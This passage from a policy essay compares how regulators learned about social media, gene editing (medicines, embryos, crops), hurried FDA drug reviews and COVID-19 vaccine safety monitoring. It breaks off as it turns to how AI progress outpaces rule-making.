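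Early rules can also reduce innovation. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues found in 2022 that about a third of the apps on Google's store disappeared after the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, took effect in 2018, and that half as many new apps arrived. Some of the lost apps were probably of little value, but small developers bore costs that Facebook could easily afford. Restrictions on social media also affect speech, and American courts have blocked several state laws on children's access for that reason. Young people use the platforms to keep up friendships and find information, and a ban would reduce these benefits along with the harms.

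These are good arguments against restricting social media in 2006, but much weaker ones against collecting evidence, which is what makes Rinehart's case for waiting persuasive. A question about Facebook in the student health survey would have restricted nobody's speech, and the company could have provided its launch dates with an afternoon's work. Facebook was already rolling out in stages for its own reasons, including limited server capacity, so researchers only needed to record the results while some colleges were still waiting.

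## How did oversight of gene editing cope with a sudden advance?

Unlike a social media company, a company that wants to sell a gene-editing treatment must first persuade a medicines regulator that its product works and is acceptably safe. CRISPR made gene editing cheap and easy soon after 2012, but the first CRISPR treatment did not reach the market until late 2023, and regulators learned a good deal in between. They coped less well with edited embryos and crops. When a scientist in China edited embryos for pregnancy in 2018, Chinese rules already forbade it but carried almost no penalties. European law treated edited crops like older genetically modified ones, and the EU will have taken ten years to change that.

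### A cheap tool in an old field

Gene editing changes DNA at a chosen place. Earlier tools required scientists to build a new protein for each target, which could take months and cost thousands of dollars. In 2012, Emmanuelle Charpentier and Jennifer Doudna described CRISPR as an editing tool. It finds its target with a short strand of RNA, and a laboratory can order a new strand for tens of dollars. By early 2013, several groups had used CRISPR to edit human cells.

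Few technologies have started so abruptly, but governments already had rules for altering genes. Most of those rules went back to an argument among biologists in the 1970s.

### Asilomar and the guidelines of 1976

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and grow the result in bacteria, a method called recombinant DNA. Some of them worried that a gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and infect people. In 1974 a committee led by Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, asked scientists to pause the most dangerous experiments. It also proposed an international conference and asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, to set up a committee to draft guidelines. According to the encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference*, the pause, the conference and the NIH committee all happened.

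About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, along with a few lawyers and 16 journalists. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* records that the scientists decided, though not unanimously, to resume recombinant DNA research under strict guidelines. The guidelines, which the NIH issued in the summer of 1976, ranked experiments by estimated risk and required more containment for the riskier ones, from an ordinary laboratory bench up to sealed rooms with airlocks. They also required some experiments to use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory, and banned a few others.

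The risk estimates were mostly guesses, so the NIH tested some of them. Its scientists put DNA from polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice, into a standard laboratory strain of the bacterium *E. coli* and exposed mice to it. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus. The NIH began loosening the guidelines in 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed no special precautions. Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015) attributes the change to growing laboratory experience and the absence of the feared harms. *Pathogen Security*, an article on biosecurity, counts it as a strength of the guidelines that the NIH could revise them without a new act of Congress. Even so, by early 1979 Maxine Singer, one of the first to urge caution, thought the NIH was moving too slowly.

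This is one of the clearest cases of regulatory learning, because the regulator looked for evidence that could prove its rules wrong and then changed them. The regulator also had unusually good conditions for learning, since few laboratories could do the work, most of them depended on NIH money, and almost nobody used the technology outside a laboratory.

Asilomar's critics object to who attended and what they discussed. Attendance was by invitation, and most of the people judging the risks wanted to do the research. The agenda concentrated on accidental release. Much of the earlier public debate had been about whether anyone should alter human beings, and the history *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* describes how that question faded as attention moved to escaped microbes and laboratory regulation. *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* adds that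 the possible use of recombinant DNA in biological weapons was among the meeting's most significant but least studied aspects. The Soviet Union, which sent scientists to Asilomar, was then starting a secret programme to develop such weapons through genetic engineering. Commerce was also outside the main discussion, although Stanford had applied for a patent on the recombinant DNA method in November 1974, during the moratorium.

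The narrow agenda probably made agreement possible in four days. *Pathogen Security* also argues that scientists avoided restrictive legislation by acting first. A critic could cite this as evidence that the scientists kept control of the decision.

The public did get a say in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where the city council debated a total ban on the day the NIH issued its guidelines. The council paused the riskier work at Harvard and MIT, asked a board of residents to study it, and in 1977 allowed it under a local ordinance. Other towns around Boston passed similar laws even as fears of the technology declined. *Asilomar Goes Underground* attributes this to the arrival of biotechnology companies, which valued the predictability of local rules much more than the academics did. A rule may therefore stay in place after the danger has faded even if people have checked it.

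### Medicine: eleven years from tool to treatment

Since 1962, American law has required drug makers to show that a drug is effective as well as safe before they sell it. They need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to test it on people, and usually begin with a few volunteers before moving to larger trials. These rules applied to CRISPR treatments from the start, without any new law.

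Regulators also had a warning from gene therapy. In 1999, 18-year-old Jesse Gelsinger died in a trial at the University of Pennsylvania. According to *Gene therapy trial characterised by hype and hubris*, the US government closed the responsible institute's trials and barred its head, James Wilson, from FDA-regulated human trials for five years.

Britain approved the first CRISPR treatment, Casgevy, in November 2023, and the FDA followed in December. Casgevy treats sickle cell disease, in which misshapen red blood cells block blood vessels and cause severe pain. Doctors remove a patient's blood stem cells, edit them to make a form of haemoglobin normally found before birth, and return them after chemotherapy. In the main trial, 29 of the 31 patients followed for long enough went at least a year without a severe pain crisis.

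The first patients had received the treatment in 2019, so trials and review took about four of the eleven years. The earlier years were spent on laboratory work, partly to meet regulators' requirements and partly because the science was hard. Approval rules were thus only one cause of the slow deployment, and they did not guarantee that regulators knew every risk. A side effect that strikes one patient in 20 has a 20% chance of not appearing at all among 31 patients. An edit in the wrong place might also cause cancer years later, so the FDA recommends following patients for up to 15 years. Regulators are learning about these long-term effects by waiting, and they began doing so while few people were exposed.

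#### A drug for one patient

Clinical trials work badly for very rare diseases. KJ Muldoon was born in August 2024 with a defect in a liver enzyme that lets ammonia build up in the blood and kills about half of affected infants. Within six months, doctors at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia and the University of Pennsylvania designed a gene-editing treatment for his mutation. They tested it in mice and monkeys, the FDA gave permission in about a week, and he received the first of three doses in February 2025. He could then eat more protein and needed half as much of one of his medicines. But his doctors had no comparison group, and they considered a liver biopsy to confirm the edit too risky.

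FDA officials proposed a way to approve such treatments in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in November 2025, and the agency issued a draft the following February, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026). The draft, *Considerations for the Use of the Plausible Mechanism Framework* (2026), is for cases where a randomised trial isn't feasible. A developer must identify the specific abnormality that causes the disease and target either that abnormality or a biological change close to it (AABB, *FDA Issues Draft Guidance Establishing Framework for Individualized Gene Therapies*, 2026). The agency also wants to know how the disease usually develops without treatment, whether the edit worked, and whether the patient improved. The FDA says the framework creates no new approval pathway and developers must still meet existing legal standards, according to McDermott's *FDA proposes new evidence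 playbook for individualized therapies*.

A second draft, *Individualized Human Genome Editing Products*, followed in October 2026. Jensen (2026) describes it as a framework for treatments that help different groups of patients with the same disease (*FDA unveils guidance for 'plug and play' gene therapies*). A developer could seek one licence for many variants (MichBio's *FDA Proposes a Path for Personalized Gene Editing*). The comment period closed on 27 November, and the draft is not yet binding.

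The main attraction for a regulator is that evidence adds up across variants. Suppose developers treat five patients for each of 60 mutations, and none has a particular side effect. The results for one mutation would show, with 95% confidence, only that fewer than 45% of patients get the side effect. Pooling all 300 patients would lower that limit to 1%, but this is valid only for risks from the parts that the treatments share, such as the particles that carry the editor into cells. Each mutation needs its own strand of guide RNA, and one strand may direct the editor to the wrong place even if the other 59 don't.

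### Embryos: a prohibition without a penalty

An edit to an embryo can pass to every later generation, so it is about as irreversible as a medical intervention can be. In 2015 a group of scientists that included Berg called for a voluntary pause, much like the one in 1974, and urged colleagues not to start pregnancies with edited embryos until society had discussed the practice.

He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, recruited couples in which the man had HIV and edited their embryos to disable CCR5, a gene that HIV needs to enter most of the cells it infects. Twin girls were born in 2018 and a third child later. The medical benefit was small, since clinics can already prevent a father from passing on HIV by washing his sperm.

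China's health ministry had already barred clinics in 2003 from altering the genes of embryos for reproduction. But before 2018 China relied mainly on administrative rules and ethical guidelines, with no clear criminal liability (Li, 2026, *The Criminal Law Regulatory Logic and Future Pathways of Gene Editing Technology*). Neither the pacing problem nor the Collingridge dilemma explains much here, because the rule was 15 years old and addressed the right danger. The rule failed because nobody was checking whether scientists obeyed it.

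*MIT Technology Review* exposed the experiment in November 2018 after finding He's documents in a public registry of clinical trials. He then announced the births in a YouTube video, which Cheng (2019) describes. Several foreign scientists had known of or suspected his plans but had not alerted the Chinese authorities. The 1974 moratorium had worked among scientists who depended on the same funder and on each other's good opinion, while He had private money and kept the work secret.

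In December 2019 a court sentenced He to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally, because China had no specific crime to charge him with. Lei and Qiu (2020), in *Chinese Bioethicists*, complained that the court had released no reasoning and that the reported wording was ambiguous. Since March 2021 an amendment has made it a crime to implant an edited or cloned embryo, punishable by up to seven years in prison.

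Japan acted much later, and its law is broader. In July 2026 its parliament banned the implantation of edited embryos, with penalties of up to ten years in prison. The law also covers embryos made from eggs and sperm grown from stem cells, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan enacts bill to regulate gene-edited 'designer babies'* (2026). Researchers must submit laboratory studies to the government at least 60 days before starting them.

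Since December 2015, the US Congress has instead used budget laws to stop the FDA from considering any trial that would lead to an edited baby. This prevents learning by doing, a reasonable restriction when mistakes are heritable. Laboratory work continues without any births, and in June 2026 scientists reported editing human embryos at the single-cell stage (Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"*). Such studies can show how accurate an editor is, but not how an edited child develops.

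### China's next scandal came from ordinary trials

*Lessons From the He Jiankui Incident*, by the Chinese bioethicists Zhai, Lei and Qiu (2019), called for careful scrutiny of many new biotechnologies, including stem cells and synthetic biology as well as gene editing. China's new criminal offence covered little more than what He had done, and the next scandal came from gene editing whose changes patients cannot pass on to their children.

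In March 2025, a month after the boy in Philadelphia received his first dose, doctors in Shanghai injected a custom gene editor into a young girl with a mild form of a rare developmental disorder. Her parents had paid $860,000 for the treatment. She died within days. Qiu (2026) reports in *What China's Gene-Editing Deaths Reveal About Its Biotech Industry* that the hospital had approved the trial itself, before it had the findings of liver and kidney damage in monkeys given similar treatments, and that the consent form did not mention the risk of death. A district health department fined the hospital about $3,600. The death became public only when *Science* and Retraction Watch reported it in July 2026. In November, the Shanghai government's investigation confirmed the lapses.

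The two children had different diseases, and the gene editors went to different organs, so the outcomes cannot show which country's system is safer. The doctors' disclosures are easier to compare. The Philadelphia doctors published their case within three months. The Shanghai team published its animal results in *Nature* without mentioning that a child had died.

The Shanghai trial was "investigator-initiated", which meant a Chinese hospital could run it without approval from the national drug regulator. McCarthy reports in *Girl's undisclosed death in gene-editing trial raises red flags* that since 2015 more than a thousand such trials of cell and gene therapies have enrolled over 30,000 people, twice as many as the trials the regulator oversaw. Cross (2026) notes in *Three deaths in China shake trust* that American biotech leaders have envied the speed of this system. It should in theory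 produce evidence quickly, but a death in another company's trial went undisclosed for about 15 months, and several researchers told Qiu that Chinese hospitals commonly leave out adverse events. If hospitals hide the worst results, regulators may learn the wrong lesson from the extra trials.

China's State Council issued the *Regulation on the Administration of Clinical Research on and Clinical Translational Application* (2025) in September 2025, and it took effect in May 2026. It brings these trials under a national framework and requires hospitals to report adverse reactions. The regulation came out ten months before the girl's death became public, so the scandal did not prompt it. It came too late to help her, but it addresses the weakness that her case exposed.

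### Crops: when the law looks at the method

Europe's main law on genetically modified organisms (GMOs), passed in 2001, exempted plants altered by mutagenesis, which then mostly meant exposing seeds to radiation or chemicals and keeping the useful mutants. CRISPR can make the same kind of change at a chosen place in the genome, with far fewer accidental changes elsewhere.

In July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the exemption from GMO approval did not cover mutagenesis techniques that had appeared or mostly developed since 2001. The ruling followed the law, which reserved the exemption for methods with a long safety record. But it meant that a plant with one deliberate deletion needed GMO approval before it could be sold, even though a plant with thousands of random mutations did not.

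The old law was also hard to enforce. No laboratory test can tell an edited plant from a natural mutant with the same DNA sequence, as the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on Plants Obtained by Certain New Genomic Techniques and Their Products* (2026) acknowledges. Inspectors therefore could not reliably find undeclared edited crops in imports.

The European Commission concluded in an April 2021 study that the 2001 GMO rules were unfit for gene-edited plants, and it proposed a replacement in July 2023. Parliament and Council adopted the replacement on 17 June 2026. It applies from 17 July 2028, ten years after the court ruling and 16 years after CRISPR's debut. Until then, edited plants remain under the 2001 rules.

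The new law creates two categories of plants. Category 1 plants could have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding, and the law treats them like conventional plants once officials have verified this. The test for category 1 limits the number and size of certain genetic changes. Category 2 plants have more complex changes and stay under GMO rules. Plants edited to tolerate herbicides or produce a known insecticide cannot be in category 1.

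France's food safety agency objected in 2023 that the proposed criteria lacked a clear scientific basis, because a small genetic change can have a large effect. The European Food Safety Authority defended the criteria. Both agencies agree that a small change can matter, but conventional breeding also produces such changes, and Europe has accepted that risk for decades.

The United States began with a different test. Under Agriculture Department rules from 1987, a plant needed review if its developer had used DNA from a plant pest, usually a soil bacterium that carries new genes into plants. A developer who used another delivery method could avoid review for the same trait. In 2016 the department decided that it did not need to regulate a mushroom edited with CRISPR to brown more slowly.

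The department proposed reforms in 2008 and 2017 and withdrew both. In 2020 it exempted many edits that conventional breeding could achieve and reviewed the rest based on the plant's traits. Farm and environmental groups sued, and in December 2024 a federal court in California struck the rule down because the department had not properly justified it. The ruling restored the 1987 approach, and the department lost a reform that drew on thirty years of experience.

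England, free to diverge from EU rules after Brexit, passed its Genetic Technology (Precision Breeding) Act in March 2023. The detailed rules for plants did not take effect until November 2025, so even the quickest of these reforms took more than two and a half years to implement after the vote.

A tomato with one small deletion and no foreign DNA would face very different treatment under these laws.

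| Law | What decides the treatment | The edited tomato |
|---|---|---|
| EU, 2001, as the court read it in 2018 | The technique and its age | Full GMO approval |
| US, 1987, in force again since 2024 | Use of plant-pest DNA | Usually no review |
| US, 2020, struck down in 2024 | Whether breeding could achieve the edit, then the trait | Exempt |
| England, 2023 | Whether breeding or nature could produce the change | Lighter rules |
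| EU, 2026, applying from 2028 | Type and number of changes, and some traits | Treated as conventional, once verified |

Officials can check whether a product falls under a rule defined by technique without predicting what the product will do. Such a rule works while the technique is a good proxy for the risk, as inserting genes from unrelated species arguably was in 2001, and goes out of date when a new method breaks that link. Compute thresholds for AI, which use the amount of training computation as a proxy for what a model can do, have a similar weakness. The European Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026) presents the new law as a reform of this kind of rule. But the law still has the same problem, because it applies only to plants made with two named families of techniques. It excludes animals, microorganisms and fungi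 because scientists know less about the effects of editing them. *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026) lists the lack of a pathway for farm animals and microorganisms among the law's remaining limits. The slow-browning mushroom, which American officials allowed in 2016, would still need full GMO approval in Europe in 2028.

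## Does deployment speed explain how well a technology was regulated?

Regulators learned most about gene-editing medicines, which have reached few patients, and least about social media, which had billions of users before most governments acted. Self-driving cars and drones fall in between. This pattern fits the claim that slower deployment leads to better regulation, but gene-editing medicines spread slowly partly because the law requires approval before sale, and the same law made companies produce evidence about them. Studies of hurried drug reviews and the record of the COVID-19 vaccines help separate the effect of slow deployment from that of the approval requirement.

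### Four technologies side by side

| | Self-driving cars | Drones | Social media | Gene editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability progress | Steady, far behind forecasts | Fast in the early 2010s, then gradual | Constant product changes | Abrupt from 2012 |
| Deployment | Very slow | Fast for hobbyists, slow for flights beyond the pilot's sight | Very fast | Slow for medicines, uneven for crops |
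| Approval before use | Permits in some states | For riskier business flights, not for hobbyists | None | For medicines, and for edited crops in Europe |
| Reversibility | High, since a company can park its fleet | High for permits, low for privately owned drones | Low once everyone has joined | None for a treated patient or edited child, though sales can stop |
| Visibility of harm | High for crashes, low for near misses | High for collisions, low for near misses | Low and disputed | High in well-run trials, low for delayed or hidden harm |
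| Who held the data | Companies, with compulsory crash reports from 2021 | The FAA and its trial partners | Companies | Developers, who had to show regulators most of it |
| Years to a specific rule | 5 to California's permits (2009–2014), 17 so far for a federal driving standard | 4 to the small-drone rule (2012–2016), 14 so far for flights beyond sight | 19 to the EU's Digital Services Act (2004–2023) | None for medicines, which older law covered; 14 for EU crops (2012–2026) |
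| Did rules change on evidence? | Permits and recalls did, driving standards have not | Rarely | Partly, and late | Yes for medicines, slowly for crops, after a scandal for embryos |

The number of years depends heavily on which event starts the count and which rule ends it. California took ten years to issue permits for self-driving cars if the count starts with the 2004 desert race instead of Google's project. Ending the count with Germany's 2017 law on illegal posts would cut the 19 years for social media to 13.

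None of the four records is good on every test of regulatory learning. The FAA collected evidence but seldom used it. NHTSA did better with particular faults, and even went back to check a remedy, but not with general standards. Social media regulators failed at the first step, collecting evidence, so they had little to interpret or correct.

Medicines regulators did best, mainly because they normally refuse a licence to a company that doesn't provide the evidence. Hospital-run trials in China lacked that check, and Europe was slow to act on what it had learned about crops.

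### How well does "slower is better" hold up?

Ranking the four technologies by how slowly they spread, and then by how much regulators learned, gives roughly the same order: gene editing, self-driving cars, drones, social media. This match is weaker evidence than it seems, because deployment speed is one of six possible explanations in the comparison, along with capability progress, prior approval, reversibility, visibility and control of the data. Two random rankings of four items match perfectly one time in 24, but if all six explanations gave random, independent rankings, at least one would match perfectly about 23% of the time. Anyone who ranks the quality of regulation also knows which technologies spread fast, so they can easily find the order they expect.

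The claim that slower deployment helps regulators is weaker when comparing uses of a single technology, where more of the other conditions stay the same. The prospect of a Christmas sales rush pushed the FAA into its fastest drone rule, on registration, while there is still no general rule for flights beyond the pilot's sight, which are rarer. In this case, slower deployment went with a slower rule and weaker evidence.

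CRISPR reached medical researchers, embryologists and plant breeders at about the same time, so capability progress cannot explain why regulators handled the three fields so differently.

Slow deployment limited the damage from mistakes, such as the faults in Cruise's and Waymo's cars. This is a good reason to go slowly, but limiting harm does not ensure that regulators learn. NHTSA did not develop a driving test for automated cars during the years when fleets were small.

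### What else differed

Prior approval is probably the most serious confounder, because it can affect both how fast a technology is deployed and how well it is regulated. A law that requires approval slows deployment and also forces companies to produce trials or risk assessments. Even if all the benefit came from this evidence and none from the slowness, the slow technologies would still be the well-regulated ones. The four cases cannot separate the two effects, because none of the technologies that needed approval spread very fast.

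Legal immunity matters too. For years, Section 230 protected social media companies from most of the lawsuits that might have given outsiders their internal documents. Carmakers have no comparable protection. As social media grew, few courts therefore demanded its data, and no regulator did.

Some harms are also much easier to see than others. A car crash leaves a wreck, and usually witnesses and a police report. A doctor treating one student could not notice a rise of two percentage points in depression among students. Visible harm may also slow deployment, since a public disaster can make a company stop, as Cruise did. If so, visible harm would produce both slow deployment and well-informed regulators.

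Politics and the courts changed some outcomes regardless of deployment speed, for example by blocking American reforms on self-driving cars and gene-edited crops. Regulation can also affect deployment speed. For example, drones rarely fly beyond their pilots' sight, partly because there is no rule for such flights.

The choice of cases can also bias the comparison. Suppose regulators handled 25 of 50 fast technologies badly and 25 of 50 slow ones badly, so that speed made no difference. Few people write histories of a slow technology that regulators handled well. If those 25 were missing from the record, every slow technology on record would have been regulated badly, compared with half of the fast ones, and speed would look like an advantage. If writers instead look for fast technologies that went wrong, the bias runs the other way. All four technologies here are famous, and nobody knows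 which bias is larger.

### Drug reviews finished in a hurry

A better test would compare similar products under the same agency and the same law. American drug reviews come close. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, drug companies pay fees that fund FDA reviewers, and the agency aims to finish 90% of reviews by a deadline. The deadline for ordinary new drugs was 12 months at first and fell to ten after 1997. The deadline for "priority" drugs, which promise a significant improvement, was six months. Missing the targets put tens of millions of dollars at risk.

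In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, and two colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved just before a review deadline later had more safety problems. FDA officials disputed the data, and the journal published a correction. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) repeated the analysis over a longer period in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*. They first checked whether deadlines changed when drugs were approved. A priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in its sixth month as in its fourth, and by the eighth month the rate had fallen almost twelvefold from that peak. Approvals showed no such peak before the deadlines existed.

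They then studied 337 new drugs approved between 1993 and 2007, comparing those approved in the last two months before a deadline with the rest. They adjusted for the disease, the year of application, priority status, how many drugs already treated the disease and how many the company had brought to market. Drugs approved just before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of later receiving a black-box warning, the FDA's most serious label warning. Their odds of withdrawal for safety reasons were 6.9 times as high. The standard errors imply 95% ranges of about 1.2 to 8.7 for the warnings and 1.5 to 32 for the withdrawals, so the size of the effect is very uncertain even if its direction is right.

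Carpenter and colleagues suspect that the last stage of FDA drug review suffers under deadlines. Staff settle a drug's label near the end, and in a 2003 government survey some described a rush to finish it. Drugs reviewed under deadlines were also less likely to go before an outside advisory committee.

In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli dispute the result. They report that the data contain several clear errors and the analysis omits obvious confounders. After correcting the data and adding controls, they find no robust or statistically significant link between time limits and later safety problems. Lanthier and Nardinelli had also challenged the 2008 study, so they may have been defending their own agency, but the errors are real either way. There were so few withdrawals that recoding a handful of drugs could change the result.

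Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found a similar pattern without using the legal deadlines. Of the approvals they studied in the US, Europe, Japan, China and South Korea, 18.6% came in December, more than double the average for other months. No country they know of judges its regulators on year-end output, and the FDA's fiscal year ends in September. They think officials were finishing pending work before the year ended. Drugs approved in December had about 20% more reports of adverse effects than drugs for the same disease approved in the same year.

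The problem with drugs approved in December seems to have been in the review, not in the drugs themselves. Cohen and colleagues used application dates to find American drugs whose reviews would have ended in December if the FDA had finished on time, and these drugs had no more adverse reports than others. The December effect was also larger in years when a greater share of approvals fell in that month.

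Cohen and colleagues estimate that hurried reviews cause between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year in the US and the EU. The lower figure assumes that hurried review caused every extra reported death, although a report shows only that someone suspected the drug. They also cannot tell whether patients were worse off overall, because they could not measure the benefit of getting drugs sooner. If regulators are normally too cautious, a hurried approval may do more good than harm.

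These studies show less about speed than they seem to. The deadline study counts a drug approved in its twelfth month of review as hurried, but not one approved in its eighth, even though the first had a longer review. The harm, if it is real, came from compressing the final checks to meet a deadline. Both studies also concern how fast officials decided, not how fast patients took up the drug.

Comparisons between periods are weaker evidence. *Era of faster FDA drug approval has also seen increased black-box warnings* (2014) found 26.7 new black-box warnings or withdrawals per 100 drugs approved after the 1992 law, compared with 21.2 before it. But drugs and methods of detecting harm also changed over those years.

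In all these studies, the measure of harm depends partly on how hard people look for it. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* (Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) followed 52 cancer drugs that the FDA approved early, on indirect signs of benefit, on condition that the companies did further studies. The FDA later took safety action on 36 of them, with a median time to first action of about two years. Of the 13 drugs whose required studies included safety analyses, 12 had a later safety action, compared with 24 of the other 39. The FDA may have asked for safety analyses on drugs it was already worried about. Or the analyses may have found harms that went unnoticed in other drugs, in which case a drug with no safety actions might simply be one that nobody had studied. The study had no comparison group of cancer drugs approved in the ordinary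 way, so it cannot show whether early approval itself made safety problems more common.

Slower approval would not have removed the need to monitor drugs once they were on the market. Yale researchers found that 71 of 222 drugs the FDA approved from 2001 through 2010 later had a withdrawal, a black-box warning or a safety announcement, according to Flatland's *One-Third Of New Drugs Had Safety Problems After FDA Approval* (2017).

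### The COVID-19 vaccines: fast and closely watched

Unlike the four technologies, the COVID-19 vaccines combined prior approval with very fast deployment. They also changed little after their release, so a report from March still described the product that people received in April. This makes them a fairly clean test of deployment speed without rapid capability progress.

The FDA authorised Johnson & Johnson's Janssen vaccine on 27 February 2021, after about 20,000 people had received it in the main trial. The vaccine turned out to carry a rare risk of blood clots combined with a shortage of platelets, the cell fragments that help blood to clot. At the rate that later emerged, 3.8 cases per million doses, a trial of that size had about a 7% chance of including any cases. It did include one, in a man, but a single case could easily have been a coincidence.

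*Safety Monitoring of the Janssen (Johnson & Johnson) COVID-19 Vaccine* (Shay, Gee and colleagues, 2021) describes two ways of catching such cases. The Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which long predates the pandemic, accepts reports from anyone. Under the emergency authorisation, doctors and clinics had to report every death and several other serious events after a COVID-19 vaccination. A new system, v-safe, sent text messages asking vaccinated people how they felt.

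The compulsory reports mattered most for detecting the clots. Almost 339,000 Janssen recipients answered v-safe surveys, enough to measure fatigue and fever accurately, but a group that size would have had only one or two clotting cases. Staff also had to read the reports, and by 21 April VAERS had processed 13,725 about the Janssen vaccine, about 270 a day, of which 97% described nothing serious. Reviewers linked three of the 88 reported deaths to the vaccine.

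On 13 April, after six reported cases, the FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended pausing the vaccine. By 12 April, Americans had received more than 6.8 million doses (*A Review on Current COVID-19 Vaccines*). It helped that the clots were unusual and that European doctors had just described similar cases after the AstraZeneca vaccine.

Ten days later, the CDC's expert advisers voted 10 to 4 to resume vaccination for all adults, with a warning, according to *Updated Recommendations from the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices* (MacNeil, Su and colleagues, 2021). By then there were 15 confirmed clotting cases, 13 of them in women aged 18 to 49. The advisers expected every million doses given to women in that age group to result in seven clotting cases and prevent 297 hospital admissions and six deaths from COVID-19. For older women, they expected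 a million doses to result in one clotting case and prevent 394 deaths.

Heart inflammation after the Pfizer-BioNTech and Moderna mRNA vaccines took longer to come to light. The FDA authorised both vaccines in December 2020 (Gargano, Wallace and colleagues, 2021, *Use of mRNA COVID-19 Vaccine After Reports of Myocarditis Among Vaccine Recipients*). Reports began to appear in April 2021, and the CDC described several cases publicly on 17 May, according to *Cardiovascular magnetic resonance findings in young adult patients with acute myocarditis*.

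| | Clots after the Janssen vaccine | Heart inflammation after mRNA vaccines |
|---|---|---|
| First US authorisation | 27 February 2021 | 11 December 2020 |
| First public action | Pause on 13 April, after 45 days | CDC notice on 17 May, after 157 days |
| Doses given | 6.8 million by 12 April | 296 million by June |
| Cases | 6 at the pause | 1,226 reports by June |
| Group most affected | Women aged 30–39, 10.6 per million doses | Males aged 12–29, 40.6 per million second doses |
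| Change in advice | Warning in April, other vaccines preferred from December | Warning in late June |

The monitoring was probably faster than the 157 days suggest. Health officials vaccinated older and high-risk people first, and healthy people aged 16 and over became eligible in Oregon only on 19 April, according to *Assessment of Risk for Sudden Cardiac Death Among Adolescents and Young Adults*. Most cases followed the second dose and young men were the most affected, so the evidence could not build up until many young men had received two doses. People had received 296 million doses by June, but far fewer of those had gone to young men.

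The American reports probably also understated the rate. *COVID-19 Vaccination and the Rate of Immune and Autoimmune Adverse Events* gives 40.6 cases per million second doses, or about one in 25,000, among males aged 12 to 29. Israel's health ministry estimated between one in 3,000 and one in 6,000 among men aged 16 to 24, according to *Myocarditis and Pericarditis Following mRNA COVID-19 Vaccination*. The age groups differ, but waiting for reports is a better way to detect a new danger than to measure how common it is. American experts estimated that a million vaccinations of males aged 12 to 29 would prevent 560 hospital admissions, and they kept recommending the vaccines.

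Officials also kept checking the Janssen vaccine after the pause ended. Oliver, Wallace and colleagues (2022), in *Use of the Janssen (Johnson & Johnson) COVID-19 Vaccine*, counted 54 clotting cases and eight deaths among people vaccinated by the end of August, out of 14.1 million doses. Only about half of these patients were women aged 18 to 49, so the April view that the risk fell mainly on that group had been partly wrong. It is also unclear whether the warning worked. Women in that age group received about 23% of doses both before and after late April. Reported cases per dose fell by about half, but the share of clotting patients who died did not fall. In December 2021 the advisers voted unanimously to prefer the mRNA vaccines, which by then were plentiful.

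Officials did well here on every test of regulatory learning. They collected unwelcome evidence, acted on it within weeks, learned that their first interpretation was incomplete, and changed their advice again.

Several things made this easier than it would be for most technologies. The clots appeared between six and 15 days after vaccination and sent every patient to hospital. The government knew how many doses people had received, so it could work out rates, which NHTSA cannot do for self-driving cars. Pausing also caused relatively little disruption, since other vaccines were available and the Janssen vaccine accounted for only 3.5% of American primary-series doses by December. But the share of people willing to take the Janssen vaccine fell from 49% to 19% within days.

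### Does speed do harm of its own?

These cases best support the view that speed matters mainly by affecting whether a system for gathering and using evidence exists before a technology is widely used. Such a system existed for the vaccines, and regulators learned quickly, but none existed for social media. In the cases of flights beyond the pilot's sight and driving standards, deployment was slow, but officials made little use of the time.

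Alternatively, speed may do harm even when monitoring is good, and the vaccines offer some support for this view. When officials paused the Janssen vaccine, they knew of six clotting cases, but 39 were eventually found among people vaccinated before the pause. The other 33 people had not yet fallen ill, or their cases had not yet been recognised or reported. If the gap came entirely from these delays, a rollout at a tenth of the pace would have left about three cases unknown when the sixth report arrived. It would also have taken about 15 months instead of 45 days to produce six reports, while COVID-19 went on killing people who could have had the vaccine.

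With the vaccines, that trade clearly favoured speed, because the clots were rare and appeared quickly. The trade would be much worse for a harm that takes three years to develop. Reports to VAERS would not have revealed it in the first six months, by which time Americans had received almost 300 million doses of mRNA vaccine. Monitoring cannot make up for speed in that case, and only a slower rollout or a longer trial would have limited the number of people exposed.

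The two readings also overlap when no regulator is prepared for a technology. VAERS was already running when the first COVID-19 vaccine arrived, and the FDA had decades of experience with drug trials. Building similar systems and expertise for a new kind of product can take years, so very fast deployment can do harm by leaving regulators no time to prepare.

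## How far does AI progress outrun the making of rules?

AI models are changing as they quickly spread, so evidence about them goes out of date while regulators are still collecting it. The COVID-19 vaccines also spread very quickly, but they stayed the same product. By a rough estimate, the longest software tasks that AI can handle became 8,000 times longer between the European Union's proposal of the AI Act and the date the Act's duties for general-purpose models became enforceable. The Act is far less outdated than that number suggests, because most of its provisions do not depend on how long a task AI can do. Thresholds based on computing power are more likely to become outdated.

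### How fast AI is improving

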